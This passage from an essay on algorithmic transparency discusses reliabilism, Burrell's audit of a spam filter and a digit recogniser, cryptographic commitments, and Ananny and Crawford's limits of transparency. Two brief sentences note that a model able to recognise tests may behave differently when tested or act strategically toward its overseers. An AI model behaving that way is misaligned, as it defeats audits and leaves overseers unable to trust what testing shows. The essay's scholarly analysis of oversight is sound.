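- They can check whether a result depends on some arbitrary feature of the model.
- The system may have a history of successful or failed use.
- Experts can judge the system and its results.

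Durán and Jongsma put most weight on expert judgement because medicine depends heavily on it. In *Response to our reviewers* (2021), they add that the list can be extended and that different evidence can support different degrees of trust.

They also argue that post-hoc explanation cannot do this job. If a second program displays the variables that supposedly produced a dose, the doctor has to trust that program too, and it may be just as opaque as the first. A third program to explain the second would have the same problem. This is a strong objection to relying on a heatmap that nobody has checked, but it does not apply to an inherently interpretable model such as the loan scorer, which needs no second program. It also does not rule out all post-hoc methods. By reliabilism's own standard, a method that had passed good tests of faithfulness would deserve belief even if nobody could follow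 how it worked.

Durán and Jongsma present reliabilism as an alternative to transparency, but they also call transparency necessary, though not sufficient, for establishing that a black box is reliable. Véliz, Prunkl and colleagues (2021) point out this tension in *We might be afraid of black-box algorithms*.

Reliabilism has an older difficulty, which philosophers call the generality problem. Any output belongs to many classes, and a system can be reliable for one but not another. The bank's model was right about 850 of 1,000 past borrowers, or 85%. Among the 750 it would have approved, it was right about 700, or 93%. Among the 250 it would have refused, it was right about 150, or 60%. An applicant whom the bank refuses belongs to both the 1,000 and the 250. The model's outputs were "true most of the time" in both classes, but 60% is much weaker support than 85% for believing that she would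 have defaulted. The bank could divide the records further, by job or age, and get different figures again. Deciding which class is relevant takes knowledge of lending as well as test results.

Durán and Jongsma stress that justified belief does not settle what to do. They describe a system that correctly detects a raised risk of serious infection in a premature baby. Some doctors would give antibiotics at once for safety, while others would wait for symptoms, also for safety, because antibiotics have side effects. A reliable prediction is compatible with both choices, so doctors still have to deliberate. Durán and Jongsma say that doctors must at least understand the input data and be able to judge whether an output is reasonable.

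### When the tests no longer fit

A model's record of success is evidence of how well it works under the conditions in which it was tested. Véliz and colleagues imagine a model that has learned to diagnose serious cancer in doubtful cases when the patient lives in a postcode with a toxic factory. This is sensible while the factory is open. If the factory closes five years later and the extra risk disappears, the model may keep diagnosing serious cancer there too often.

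Suppose, with invented numbers, that 60 of every 100 doubtful cases in that postcode were serious when researchers tested the model, and only 20 are serious now. If the model still calls all of them serious, its mistakes have doubled from 40 to 80. Ordinary monitoring may miss the change, because once a surgeon has removed a tumour, nobody can tell whether it would have become dangerous, just as the bank never learns whether the applicants it refused would have repaid. Véliz and colleagues argue that only randomised trials can expose overtreatment of this kind. Unlike aspirin, which works the same way from year to year, many models also change as they take in new data.

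Understanding how the model works would help a doctor see which changes to watch for. If she knew that it relied on the postcode, and also knew about the factory, she would have a reason to retest it when the factory closed. She would not get that reason from an error rate alone, though she would need to know the area to benefit from understanding the model. In *The Allure of Simplicity*, Grote similarly traces part of the problem with opaque medical models to the question of whether their results will carry over to new settings, and treats reliabilism as one possible remedy alongside explanation and interpretable design. Testing is harder still for some systems, because a model that can recognise a test may behave differently during it.

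A test can also measure the wrong things. If developers validated dose-AI by how much tumours shrank, it could pass every test while causing nerve damage that nobody recorded. Its doses might also reflect a judgement about how much pain an extra month of life is worth. Véliz and colleagues worry that when a system is opaque, a doctor and patient cannot find or question such judgements. Inspecting the system might not reveal these problems either, since Adebayo and colleagues found explanations ineffective at revealing problems that people did not already know about. Asking patients what they care about before choosing what to measure would probably help more than inspection.

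Reliabilists can reply that all this calls for better tests. They are right, and better tests may be enough where tests are repeatable and mistakes show up quickly. Their case is weakest for rare disasters and for harms that nobody records.

### Whether machines face a higher standard than people

In 2018 a committee of the UK House of Lords wrote that nobody should deploy an AI system with a substantial effect on people's lives unless it can give a "full and satisfactory explanation" of its decisions. Zerilli, Knott and colleagues (2018) object in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making* that people do not meet this standard. A loan officer may favour a well-dressed applicant without realising it and sincerely give another reason, yet nobody asks for a record of what happened in her brain.

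Zerilli and colleagues do support some right to an explanation, but they object to the kind of explanation people demand. They use the philosopher Daniel Dennett's distinction between three ways of explaining behaviour. The *physical stance* refers to matter and its properties, the *design stance* to how the parts of a mechanism work together, and the *intentional stance* to beliefs and desires. If Mary stays in on Saturday because she spent too much last week and is saving for a house, her friends can understand her from those reasons, without any neuroscience. Zerilli and colleagues think explanations of algorithmic decisions should also be of this everyday kind, because an account of a network's internal structure would usually be too long and technical to help anyone decide what to do.

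*Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics*, by Hill, reduces the double standard argument to two premises. The first is that opaque AI is at least as transparent as human decision-makers. The second is that, if this is true, it is a mistake to worry that AI should be more transparent. Hill rejects the second premise because people may be opaque in ways that others have long experience of handling, while an AI system may be opaque in quite different ways.

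Günther and Kasirzadeh (2021), in *Algorithmic and human decision making*, defend a higher standard for machines with the case of Lion Air Flight 610, a Boeing 737 MAX that crashed in 2018, killing 189 people. An automatic system relied heavily on one sensor to measure the plane's angle. When the sensor failed, the system pushed the nose down. In everyday terms, the system "believed" that the nose was too high and "decided" to lower it. That explanation is accurate but useless to an engineer who wants to prevent another crash, because she needs to know that the design let a single faulty sensor cause a disaster.

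Günther and Kasirzadeh accept that design explanations can matter for people too, as when a neurological disorder makes someone swear involuntarily. But engineers can usually examine and change an algorithm more easily than anyone can examine or change a brain, and they are responsible for the algorithm's design. So machines should meet a higher standard by default, though exceptions are possible if that standard would keep a valuable but opaque system out of use.

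This seems right for safety engineering. But the aircraft's system was ordinary software whose rules people had written. An engineer could have found its dependence on one sensor by reading the design before it failed. She could find the same fault in a neural network by listing its inputs, but she could not expect to find every dangerous rule the network had learned. The case supports inspecting whatever can be inspected, but it does not show that a trained network's weights will be informative.

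### Reasons in one person's case

A refused applicant can accept that the bank's model is reliable and still ask why the bank refused her in particular. The model's error record contains no fact about her that she could dispute.

Zerilli and colleagues are right that a human official's stated reason may not describe how the official actually reached the decision. But the reason still gives a claimant something to dispute. If she is refused a benefit because her savings are too high, she can try to show that they aren't. An essay on Verfassungsblog, a forum on constitutional law, argues that public agencies should meet the same standard when they use AI. They should explain their decisions in ordinary language and remain fully responsible for them, even if part of the calculation is opaque.

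That works only if the agency lets its decision depend on the reason in the letter. Suppose an official receives a refusal from an opaque model and then looks for a plausible reason to put in the letter. If the claimant disproves it, the official can look for another. The model's reliability cannot protect the claimant from this. To prevent it, the agency would have to follow a rule it can state, or let a person with authority decide on grounds she is prepared to defend. *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability*, a 2025 review of the medical debate, similarly finds a compelling case against black boxes that act on their own, but not against every medical system that lacks explanations.

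### Three things a person might need to see

In a 2020 paper, the philosopher Kathleen Creel distinguishes three kinds of transparency, whereas much of this dispute treats a system as either open or closed. *Functional* transparency is knowledge of the algorithm, the general rule the system uses to get from inputs to outputs. *Structural* transparency is knowledge of how the code carries out that algorithm. *Run* transparency is knowledge of what happened on one occasion, including the data and the hardware.

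The loan scorer could go wrong at any of these levels. Its algorithm might deduct too much for debt. The algorithm might be sound, but a programmer might have written "more than 25" instead of "25 or more", so an applicant who followed the bank's advice and reached exactly 25 would still be refused. Or the algorithm and the code might both be correct, but on the day she applied the program read three late payments from her file instead of two and gave her 6 points instead of 16. Studying the formula would not reveal either of the last two mistakes.

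So the right kind of access depends on the purpose. A scientist studying the causes of default needs functional transparency, an engineer looking for a bug needs to see the code, and an applicant who suspects a mistake in her case needs the record of the run. Functional transparency is the hardest of these to get in a large neural network. Even if nobody can state the rule that the network has learned, the bank can still keep a record of which version it used and what data went in. If the arguments from reliability succeed, people can often do without functional transparency, but a bank still has no excuse for failing to keep that record.

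### Proving that everyone got the same rule

A bank may have reasons not to publish its rule even when it could. *Algorithmic decision-making based on machine learning from big data* considers several, including customers' privacy, the company's competitive position and the risk that people will game the system. Secrecy creates a problem of its own, because the bank could quietly use one rule for most applicants and a harsher one for people it dislikes. In *Accountable Algorithms*, published in 2017, Joshua Kroll and his co-authors show how cryptography could rule this out while the rule stays secret. For the loan scorer, the procedure would go roughly like this:

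1. Before it sees any applications, the bank fixes its rule R and picks a long random number k. It publishes c = H(R, k), where H is a function that turns any file into a short code. Nobody can feasibly work back from c to the rule, or find a different rule that gives the same code. The bank has in effect put its rule in a sealed envelope, which cryptographers call a *commitment*.
2. When someone applies, the bank commits to her data x in the same way. It can show her x, so that she can correct it.
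3. The bank sends her its decision y with a *zero-knowledge proof*. This is a piece of mathematics that lets her computer check that the bank knows an R and k that match c, and that applying R to x gives y. She learns nothing else about the rule.
4. Other applicants check their decisions against the same c. If every proof is valid, the bank applied one rule to all of them and chose it in advance.
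5. If a dispute arises, a court or regulator can order the bank to hand over R and k, recompute the code and read the rule.

For decisions that involve chance, such as a visa lottery, Kroll and his co-authors add a way to generate random numbers that the agency cannot influence. The method does not require anyone to understand the rule. In principle, a bank could use it for a neural network as well as for a weighted sum, because the proof shows only that the bank ran the program it committed to.

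Kroll and his co-authors call the result *procedural regularity*. It is a stronger assurance than the bank's word, and for this purpose it is better than a published formula, which might not be the one the bank used. But a bank can also prove that it followed an unjust rule. It could commit to deducting 15 points from everyone in a poor neighbourhood, do so without exception, and give each of them a valid proof. It could also prove that its rule has no input for race, although the neighbourhood might stand in for race.

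Princeton CITP's *What does it mean to ask for an “explainable” algorithm?* describes cases in which people understand how an algorithm works and still object that it is unjust. They may say that nobody has explained it when they mean that nobody has justified it by showing how it is consistent with law or ethics. A regulator who opens the commitment can read the 15-point deduction and measure how it affects different groups, but she still needs a standard of fairness to judge it by and the power to make the bank change it.

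## What Burrell found by inspecting a spam filter and a digit recogniser

A regulator who opens the bank's sealed rule can read it because it has only three weights. In 2016 Jenna Burrell, a researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, tried to read two models that were harder to understand but still small, one that recognises handwritten digits and one that filters spam. Her paper, *How the Machine "Thinks"*, examines why systems like these are opaque and which remedies could help.

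Burrell called her method a lightweight code audit. She read technical papers and companies' public descriptions of their products, then ran two exercises from an online course by the computer scientist Andrew Ng and altered them to see what happened. She had all the code, data and weights, so secrecy could not be the reason if she failed to explain a result.

### Secrecy, illiteracy and mismatch

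Burrell distinguishes three forms of opacity. The most familiar is deliberate secrecy by companies or governments. A company may want to protect a trade secret, hide something from its customers, or keep spammers from learning how to get around its filter. Regulators could require disclosure, or have a trusted auditor examine the code and keep it confidential.

Technical illiteracy is a different problem. Most people cannot read code, so they learn nothing from seeing it published. Burrell proposes educating both the public and people such as journalists who investigate algorithms on the public's behalf.

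The last form affects experts too. Training adjusts many weights together until the errors are small, and nothing in that procedure favours steps a person would recognise as reasoning. Burrell describes a mismatch between this kind of optimisation and the way people think. She argues that even when the code is clear and the data familiar, the rule that emerges from running one on the other can be hard to follow. *Data over dialogue* (2025), a paper on medical AI, calls this "cognitive mismatch" and concentrates on it because several powerful kinds of medical model have it. Burrell suggests avoiding machine learning for some critical decisions, using fewer features, or checking a model's results for discrimination without trying to read the model.

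A remedy for one form of opacity may do nothing for another. If a company published the weights of a neural network, it would end the secrecy but not the mismatch. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) adopts this part of Burrell's argument and applies it to AI governance, distinguishing six forms of opacity.

### Twenty-five pictures of a digit recogniser

The digit recogniser is a neural network that looks at small grey images and decides which digit each one shows. A write-up of the course exercise, *Neural Networks Learning* (2018), gives the details. Each image has 20 × 20 pixels, so the network has 400 features. These feed into 25 *hidden units*, so called because they sit between the input and the output. Each unit computes

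a = g(b + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w₄₀₀x₄₀₀), where g(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ)

Here x₁ to x₄₀₀ are the brightness values of the pixels, the w's are the unit's weights, b is a constant that training also sets, and g converts the total to a number between 0 and 1. Ten output units, one for each digit, combine the 25 results in the same way, and the network chooses the digit whose unit has the highest output. Counting the constants, the network has 25 × 401 + 10 × 26 = 10,285 weights.

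Each of the network's 25 hidden units has 400 weights, one per pixel, so a programmer can arrange a unit's weights in a square and shade them by value. The resulting picture shows which pixels push that unit up or down. Burrell found only blurry patches of light and dark in these pictures, with none of the horizontal bars, closed loops or diagonals that a person could use to describe a 7 or a 9. She concluded that the network does not divide the task into steps that people would understand. Training does not favour such steps, because it adjusts the weights only to get the digits right.

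*Neural Networks Learning* interprets the same kind of picture differently, saying that the hidden units correspond roughly to detectors for strokes and other patterns. Neither account tests its interpretation, for example by showing the network isolated strokes and recording which units respond. The pictures also depend on how the network was built and trained. *Visualization of MLP weights on MNIST*, an example in the documentation of the software library scikit-learn, notes that longer training would make its pictures look much smoother. *The weights learned by the 100 hidden units*, a lecture slide from the University of Toronto, shows a network whose units did learn mostly local features, which combine to form an accurate copy of any handwritten 2. Burrell's pictures therefore show that a network can work without learning obvious strokes, but not that networks never learn them.

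A second training run on the same images produces different pictures because the program starts from random weights, in this exercise between −0.12 and 0.12. The starting weights must be random because 25 units that began with identical weights would compute the same thing, receive the same corrections and stay identical. Random weights let the units specialise, but chance then influences what each one specialises in. The order of the units is also arbitrary, because swapping two of them along with their connections leaves every output unchanged. Many quite different sets of weights also recognise digits about equally well. In the exercise, accuracy on the training images was about 95% and varied by only about one percentage point between runs.

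An explanation of what "unit 9" does therefore applies only to one trained copy of the network. If a bank retrained a model like this every month, an auditor could not assume that last month's notes on its hidden units still applied.

### A spam filter with 1,899 weights

The spam filter has no hidden units. *Programming Exercise 6*, the course handout, explains how a program prepares the body of an email. It puts everything in lower case, replaces each web address with "httpaddr" and each number with "number", and reduces words to their stems, so that "discounts" and "discounting" both become "discount". Then it checks the result against a list of 1,899 words that each occur at least 100 times in the course's collection of emails. Every word on the list is a feature, with the value 1 if the email contains it and 0 if it doesn't, so word order and repetition make no difference.

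The model itself is a linear support vector machine, which, once trained, is a weighted sum like the loan scorer:

score = b + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w₁₈₉₉x₁₈₉₉

An email with a score above zero counts as spam. The constant b, called the intercept, is the same for every email. After training on 4,000 emails, the filter classified about 98.5% of another 1,000 correctly.

Burrell listed the words with the largest weights in the spam filter. The top three were "our" (0.501), "click" (0.464) and "remov" (0.418). *Spam Classification* (2018) repeated the exercise with different software and got 0.501, 0.466 and 0.423. The results agree closely because this kind of model has a single best set of weights for a given set of emails and settings, so retraining does not scramble them as it does in the digit recogniser.

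Some of the leading words look like spam, such as "guarante", "price" and "dollar". Others, such as "our" and "will", turn up in every sort of email. The stem "basenumb" probably comes from "base64", a way of encoding attachments, because in the handout "EC2", the name of an Amazon service, becomes "ecnumb". The top fifteen in *Spam Classification* also include "nbsp", which is web code for a blank space, and the fragments "lo" and "ga". Burrell's list leaves out these three, which makes the filter seem somewhat more sensible than it is.

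Burrell also worried that a filter trained on "Nigerian" advance-fee scams, in which a stranger promises a fortune in return for a smaller payment, might learn to block honest emails that mention Nigeria. She looked up the word and found a weight of −0.0019, less than a two-hundredth the size of the weight on "our". If anything, it made an email slightly less likely to be marked as spam.

Reading the weights gave Burrell a strong answer to the narrow question of how the word "Nigeria" affects an email's score. Because the score is a sum, adding the word changes it by −0.0019 whatever else the email contains. Burrell could learn this for every possible email from one number, whereas someone without access to the weights could only have tested a sample. The word also met the handout's threshold of 100 occurrences, so missing data does not explain why its weight is close to zero.

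### Why one email was blocked

Burrell then tried to find out why the filter had caught one scam email. When she removed the sums of money and the word "please", the filter no longer classified it as spam. That looks like a believable explanation, since strangers who write politely about large sums of money are often scammers.

It is also a true counterfactual in Wachter and colleagues' sense, because the result would have been different without those words. But other deletions might have worked as well. In *Spam Classification*, "pleas" has a weight of 0.261, and "dollarnumb", the stem for an amount in dollars, has at most 0.246. Together they add no more than about 0.51 to a score, roughly as much as "our" alone. If the email also contained "our", deleting that harmless word could have had the same effect, but nobody would have found that explanation convincing. Burrell noticed that innocuous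 words such as "visit" also counted towards spam, and she doubted that her explanation was correct because she thought she had imposed a human story on a statistical calculation.

A list of top words has a related weakness. The handout's sample email contains 45 of the 1,899 words, so its score is the sum of 45 weights and the intercept. The table compares two emails that also contain 45 of these words each. The weights of the three leading words come from Burrell, and the other numbers are invented.

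| | Email A | Email B |
|---|---|---|
| "our", "click" and "remov" | 0.501 + 0.464 + 0.418 = +1.383 | absent |
| Remaining words | 42 × −0.03 = −1.260 | 45 × +0.02 = +0.900 |
| Intercept | −0.400 | −0.400 |
| **Score** | **−0.277** | **+0.500** |
| **Result** | Delivered | Blocked |

Email A contains the three most suspicious words but gets through because 42 slightly reassuring words outweigh them. Email B contains none of the three, yet the filter blocks it. If its sender asked for the main reason, the only accurate answer would be that many words each contributed a little.

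Burrell discusses Gmail, which at the time showed users one reason a message was in their spam folder, for example that other people had marked similar messages as scams. She writes that a short explanation like this, or a list of the ten most heavily weighted words in the email, is at best incomplete and at worst "false reassurance". Users come away thinking they know how the filter works, and they may stop asking questions about it.

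This criticism is fair to lists that leave out most of the sum, but a short explanation can still be useful. A sender who wants her message delivered can act on "remove the sums of money and 'please'" without knowing the other weights. She would be misled only if she took this advice as a general account of what raises a message's spam score.

The full list of 45 contributions would be completely faithful to the model, but the only explanation for why "our" counts so heavily would be that its weight, like those in the loan scorer, fitted the training data. A person who recognises the scam would say that a stranger is offering money in order to get money, but the filter has no feature for this.

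### What a neutral weight leaves open

Burrell took the weight on "Nigeria" as reassuring evidence about the filter's fairness. The weight rules out a penalty for using that word, but it doesn't show that the filter treats Nigerians' emails like anyone else's, because other words common in their emails may count towards spam. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that business letters from Lagos often contain "dear", "sir" and "kindly", and that scammers' letters do too. If training gave these words weights of 0.15, 0.12 and 0.10, they would push a typical honest letter's score 0.37 points towards spam, even with a neutral weight on "Nigeria".

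Salih and Wang (2024), in *Are Linear Regression Models White Box and Interpretable?*, point out that a weight in a linear model describes the effect of changing one feature while all the others stay the same. Real features tend to change together, so the weight may describe a situation that seldom occurs. They conclude that people should treat linear models with as much caution as complex ones. That is too pessimistic for the spam filter. For example, they say that linear models cannot explain an individual case, but anyone with the weights can list exactly what each word added to one email's score. Their warning about correlated features does apply, however, and limits what an auditor can conclude from a single weight.

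An auditor could find out whether the filter disadvantages Nigerian senders by comparing how often it blocks legitimate emails from Nigeria and from elsewhere, much as the bank could compare its refusals. Burrell's exercise lacks the information for this comparison because the course removed the headers, which show where an email came from. This filter therefore could not have penalised a sender's location directly, though a commercial filter that uses headers could.

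Her examples are also tiny. The handout says that in practice filters often use 10,000 to 50,000 words, and large neural networks have billions of weights. Burrell's difficulties are more likely than her successes to carry over to large systems. If an expert with full access cannot say what 25 hidden units do, the same method is unlikely to work better on more units. But we cannot infer anything about Gmail from the neutral weight on "Nigeria", and a failure to read one small network by eye does not show that better tools would fail on a large one. The study also rests on one reader's interpretation of a few pictures and one email. It shows that complete access can leave a simple question unanswered, but it does not measure how often that happens.

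Burrell still favoured audits. She warned that auditors would take a very long time to untangle large systems built from many parts by teams of programmers. For machine learning, she added, the code alone would not be enough. She wanted lawyers, social scientists and experts in the relevant field to work on the problem alongside computer scientists. Ananny and Crawford later drew on her work in their critique of transparency.

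### When AI tools can read the code

In 2016, someone who could not program had to learn or find help before she could understand a piece of code. Now she can ask an AI model to explain the code in plain language, or to run the program and look up the weight on "Nigeria". For published code, this removes much of the illiteracy Burrell described.

It may also help people find mistakes. *Spam Classification* contains one that a beginner would probably miss. Its word list numbers the words from 1, but Python numbers list positions from 0. As a result, the function that converts a new email records "anyon", word 86, in the position that belongs to word 87. A filter using this function would score the email on the wrong words. The post's accuracy figures and weights are sound because they come from emails the course had already converted.

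A layperson who relies on an AI tool still has to know what to ask and has to trust the answer. Durán and Jongsma raised the same difficulty about using one program to explain another. The layperson can partly avoid it by asking for a test whose result she can see, such as the email's score with and without a certain word. *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* (2026) adds that "illiteracy" is too narrow a name for people's practical limits. The training data and the connections inside a model may be too numerous for anyone to go through, however well they read code.

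AI tools help much less with secrecy, because they cannot explain a file that nobody has released. The social network X published code that affects how visible posts are. An independent blogger's post, *excluded to reduce gameability*, reports that the company withheld the instructions for an AI model that detects coordinated spam. The post's title is the reason given in the code. *Demoted, but not labelled*, by the same blogger, reports that some of the instructions were still visible elsewhere in the code. They are in plain English, so anyone who reads English could follow them without help from a programmer or an AI tool. Secrecy is therefore the main obstacle to understanding the part that X withheld. *The What, the Why, and the How of Artificial Explanations* (2018) notes that secrecy is hard to remove and that people may sometimes want to keep it, as they might if publication helped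 spammers.

The same paper predicted that explanation software could deal with the mismatch as well as with illiteracy. An AI tool could explain the digit recogniser's training procedure, because people wrote that part. But the rule for telling a 3 from an 8 is spread over 10,285 numbers rather than written in the code. A fluent description of those numbers might be made up, as Burrell feared her explanation of the scam email was, so a reader would need separate evidence that it was faithful. Researchers have developed tests for this, and some have begun to identify what parts of much larger networks compute.

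*From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* also describes a problem outside Burrell's three forms of opacity, in which the system behaves strategically towards the people overseeing it. Her spam filter gave the same email the same score whether or not she was watching, so she could delete a word, run the filter again and attribute any change in the score to that word. An auditor cannot assume the same consistency in a model that responds to signs of being tested.

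## Ananny and Crawford's ten limits of transparency

Burrell had complete access to two small models and still could not say for certain why one email was blocked. In *Seeing without knowing* (online 2016, print 2018), the media and technology scholars Ananny and Crawford argue that even reading a model perfectly would not be enough to hold it accountable. They treat the wish to open up algorithms as the latest form of an old belief that people who can see a thing can control it, and they give ten reasons why this belief fails. For accountability, they propose studying the whole arrangement of people, institutions, data and code in which an algorithm works.

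### How openness became an ideal

According to Ananny and Crawford, the assumption that observing a system lets people understand it and then govern it rests on the correspondence theory of truth, which says that a statement is true if it matches the facts. If the facts lie inside a system and only need to be uncovered, then every disclosure brings observers closer to the truth.

Sweden's Freedom of the Press Act of 1766 gave publishers a legal right to see government records. In the 1790s the English philosopher Jeremy Bentham recommended designing buildings so that the people inside could be observed, on the principle that "the more strictly we are watched, the better we behave". Authorities also forced visibility on people who could not refuse it. In eighteenth-century New York, "lantern laws" made enslaved Black, mixed-race and Indigenous people carry lamps after dark unless a white person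 was with them.

In the twentieth century, American lawmakers made disclosure routine through laws on public records, food labels, lending terms and environmental impact. As the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Transparency's AI Problem* explains, the Freedom of Information Act of 1966 opened government records to anyone who asks, subject to exemptions that Congress wanted officials to read narrowly. Similar thinking guides policy on automated decisions today. According to the essay *If transparency is the solution, are we really addressing the problems*, transparency has become a dominant response to the failings of such systems, based on the assumption that those failings come from a lack of information.

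### Where the chain breaks

Two of the ten limits are reasons for caution before disclosing anything. Openness can do harm, because people without power sometimes need secrecy. The Underground Railroad, which helped people escape slavery in the United States, could not have worked in public. Companies make a similar argument when they keep their rules secret to stop people from gaming them.

Demands for transparency can also suggest a false choice between total secrecy and total openness. WikiLeaks released a whole database of American military reports from Afghanistan, and agreed to some redactions only because its press partners insisted. Edward Snowden, who leaked documents from American and British intelligence agencies, refused to publish everything and let journalists he trusted decide what people needed to know. A bank could also take a middle course by sealing its scoring rule and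 opening it only for a court, as Kroll and his co-authors suggested.

An organisation that discloses its records can still control what people see. It can hide a document by releasing too many others with it. If a court orders it to share its records, it can print all of them and leave the incriminating page among hundreds of reams of paper. A well-meaning agency can hide information by accident when it publishes more than anyone can sort.

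Professions also limit transparency. They control who may do their work and who may judge it, and full openness would reveal how much they depend on unwritten judgement. Ananny and Crawford mention science advisers who perform openness to establish themselves as experts, and tobacco companies that used public research to keep producing other explanations for the effects of smoking. The tobacco example fits their heading less well, because the companies were exploiting other people's openness.

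Disclosure also captures a system at only one moment. If the bank retrains its model every month, the version it published in March may not be the one that refused an applicant in June. Kemper and Kolkman (2019), in *Transparent to whom?*, add that developers replace models so often that one in use today may be gone next week. Keeping a dated copy of every version would largely solve this for a bank, but not for a social media platform, whose behaviour also depends on what millions of users were doing at the time.

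Even people who see the right version may not understand it, because people often learn how a complex system works by changing it. Ananny and Crawford point to Friedrich Froebel, the inventor of the kindergarten, who gave children objects to combine so that they could discover how patterns arise from simple parts. They also point to later construction kits that deliberately hide certain mechanisms and let children experiment with the rest. Burrell's study supports the point. She learned little from pictures of a network's weights, but when she deleted words from an email and ran the filter again, she found a change that reversed the result.

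Sometimes even a system's builders cannot explain its results, which is Burrell's third form of opacity. In 2015 Google's photo app labelled Black people as gorillas, and engineers with full access to the system could not say exactly what had gone wrong. Some evidence also disappears before a freedom of information request could obtain it. For example, a program might infer a person's probable race, use it in a calculation and then discard it.

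The remaining limits affect people who understand a system and want that understanding to have some effect. Disclosure often leaves individuals to find the information, interpret it and compare it with the alternatives. A loan applicant, for example, would have to study several banks' scoring rules before deciding where to apply. Ananny and Crawford call this a neoliberal idea of agency because it treats oversight as careful consumer choice.

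Exposure also has little effect on those powerful enough to endure it. Data brokers, companies that trade in personal information, have outlasted many calls for transparency, partly because data is hard to trace once it enters their market. If wrongdoing continues after everyone knows about it, people may become cynical and behave worse themselves.

Finally, Ananny and Crawford found little research to confirm that transparency makes people trust an organisation. Experimenters have since tested whether it makes users trust AI. Distrust can also lead people to keep secrets. Leonardo da Vinci, for example, would not publish the details of his submarine because he expected evil men to use it for murder at sea.

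Most of these limits rest on one or two examples, so the list shows how transparency can fail, but not how often it does or which failures matter most.

### Looking across instead of inside

Ananny and Crawford's alternative draws on actor-network theory, a sociological approach that explains events by the links among people, organisations and objects. On this view, the bank's loan scorer is one part of an *assemblage*, along with the agency that supplies credit records, the staff who chose the features, the loan officers who apply the score and the office that handles complaints. To hold the assemblage accountable, people have to look across it and see how the parts affect one another.

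The bank example can illustrate this, though Ananny and Crawford do not work through a case themselves. Suppose loan officers can overrule the model, and they approve 40 of every 100 existing customers it refuses but only 10 of every 100 newcomers it refuses (the numbers are invented). The formula treats both groups identically, so an auditor who read only the formula would miss this difference.

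People can also correct a model's faults. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, staff who answer calls about possible child abuse use a machine-learning tool to help decide which families to investigate. The political theorist Zeynep Pamuk reports in *Beyond transparency* that one group of researchers found racial disparities in the tool's predictions, but that staff had reduced these disparities in practice because they did not trust its recommendations. Inspecting the tool alone would have given a misleading picture of how the county treated families.

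Ananny and Crawford also draw a question about accountability from each limit, here in shortened form.

| Limit | Question for accountability |
|---|---|
| Disconnection from power | Who can afford to ignore exposure, and what gives them that power? |
| Harm | Who risks suffering harm, and who risks causing it? |
| Deliberate occlusion | Where does the system direct people's attention when there is too much to read? |
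| False binaries | What kind and degree of visibility would achieve the aim? |
| Burden on individuals | Do people have the motives, skills and organisations to oversee the system together? |
| Uncertain effect on trust | Who trusts or suspects whom, and where would transparency matter? |
| Professional boundaries | Whose expertise carries authority, and how did they get it? |
| Seeing without understanding | Who can experiment with the system, and who decides which changes matter? |
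| Technical limits | Does anyone understand the system well enough to use it, or should nobody build it? |
| Change over time | Who was responsible at each stage? |

The question about technical limits is the most demanding for institutions, because one possible answer is that a system should not exist. London would object that good test results can justify using a system nobody understands. The list has a larger weakness. It contains questions that a forum, in Bovens's sense, might ask, but it does not establish a forum or specify who must answer and what happens if they refuse.

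Pamuk makes a more specific proposal that officials give a *system-level justification*, publicly defending the goals they set for the system, how they traded one kind of error against another, and the resulting gains and losses for different groups. Legislators, participants in public hearings and protesters could then judge this defence by political standards and punish the officials if they found it inadequate.

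Her best example comes from 2020, when the British government cancelled A-level exams because of the pandemic and assigned grades with an algorithm based on each school's past results and students' rank within their school. Almost 40% of students received lower grades than they expected, and good students at large state schools lost most. A list of variables and weights would have shown that school size affected grades, but not whether it should have. Officials said they had wanted to prevent grade inflation and keep the spread of grades close to that of earlier years, and critics could connect those aims to the students who lost out. After public protests, the head of the exams regulator and the most senior civil servant in the education department resigned.

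Pamuk credits the official explanations with making this possible. But hundreds of thousands of families already knew what grades they had expected and what they had received, and might have protested without hearing the government's reasons. The case is consistent with her proposal but doesn't show that the justification made the difference.

### An audience that can object

Kemper and Kolkman argue that transparency does not produce accountability without an informed and critical audience. They draw on fieldwork covering eight models in government and industry, including the 2050 Calculator, a British government model of energy use and emissions that anyone could examine. Its developers noticed that very few people looked at the documentation. They also felt that outsiders had become less inclined to dispute the model's results because its openness made it seem credible. These are the developers'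 impressions, with no comparison group, but they suggest that people may treat openness as a substitute for checking.

Another case was Pensim2, a British model of future pensions. The United States Congressional Budget Office, which reviewed it, was well qualified because it used the same type of model, one that simulates individual people over time. For the same reason, Kemper and Kolkman doubt that the office would have questioned that type of model. Pensim2's own developers knew only some parts of it well. One developer could follow the spreadsheets but had no idea where the numbers in them came from. A useful critic needs both competence and independence, but people usually gain the competence by working with similar models.

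Kemper and Kolkman are less persuasive about speed. They say that regular critical review would defeat the purpose of a fast model, since studying it takes much longer than running it. But if the bank uses one formula for 10,000 applicants, a reviewer can examine the formula once and check a sample of the cases.

In *Towards Meaningful Transparency in Civic AI Systems* (2025), Murray-Rust, Alfrink and Zaga treat the limits as a reason to design disclosure better. They use an existing distinction between *nominal* transparency, where information is merely available, and *effective* transparency, where someone can understand and use it. They call transparency meaningful only if it is technically possible, relates to people's lives and gives them some way to act.

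Turkopticon, one of their examples, shows how this can work. Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small online tasks for pay, gave workers no way to share information about the clients who set the tasks. Researchers built Turkopticon as a separate service that made clients' conduct visible, especially when it was bad. Workers could then act together to get better jobs. This answers the worry about burdening individuals, because no worker had to investigate every client alone. It also helped that the information was about behaviour workers could recognise without technical training.

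Pamuk argues that when the information is technical, transparency gives power to the AI specialists who interpret it, and who often work for the companies that supply the tools. Even honest specialists may leave the public without an answer. Allegheny County, for example, published much of its data and methods and commissioned outside evaluations. The tool's designers reported that it reduced racial bias, while other researchers argued that it discriminated against poor families. The dispute remained largely academic, and in Pamuk's view the county never properly defended its choices to the people most affected.

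Disclosure may help even when hardly anyone reads it. De Troya, Enbergs and colleagues (2026), in *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance*, cite research on algorithm registers, the public lists in which authorities describe the algorithms they use. Preparing an entry can prompt officials to review a system and its risks. Such a review improves management, but it provides accountability only if someone outside the authority can question the result.

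### How being watched changes expert work

An audience can also do damage. The philosopher C. Thi Nguyen, in *Transparency is Surveillance*, starts from O'Neill's worry that people who must explain themselves in public will become evasive. He argues that they may also start to do their work worse:

1. Public transparency requires experts to justify their actions to non-experts.
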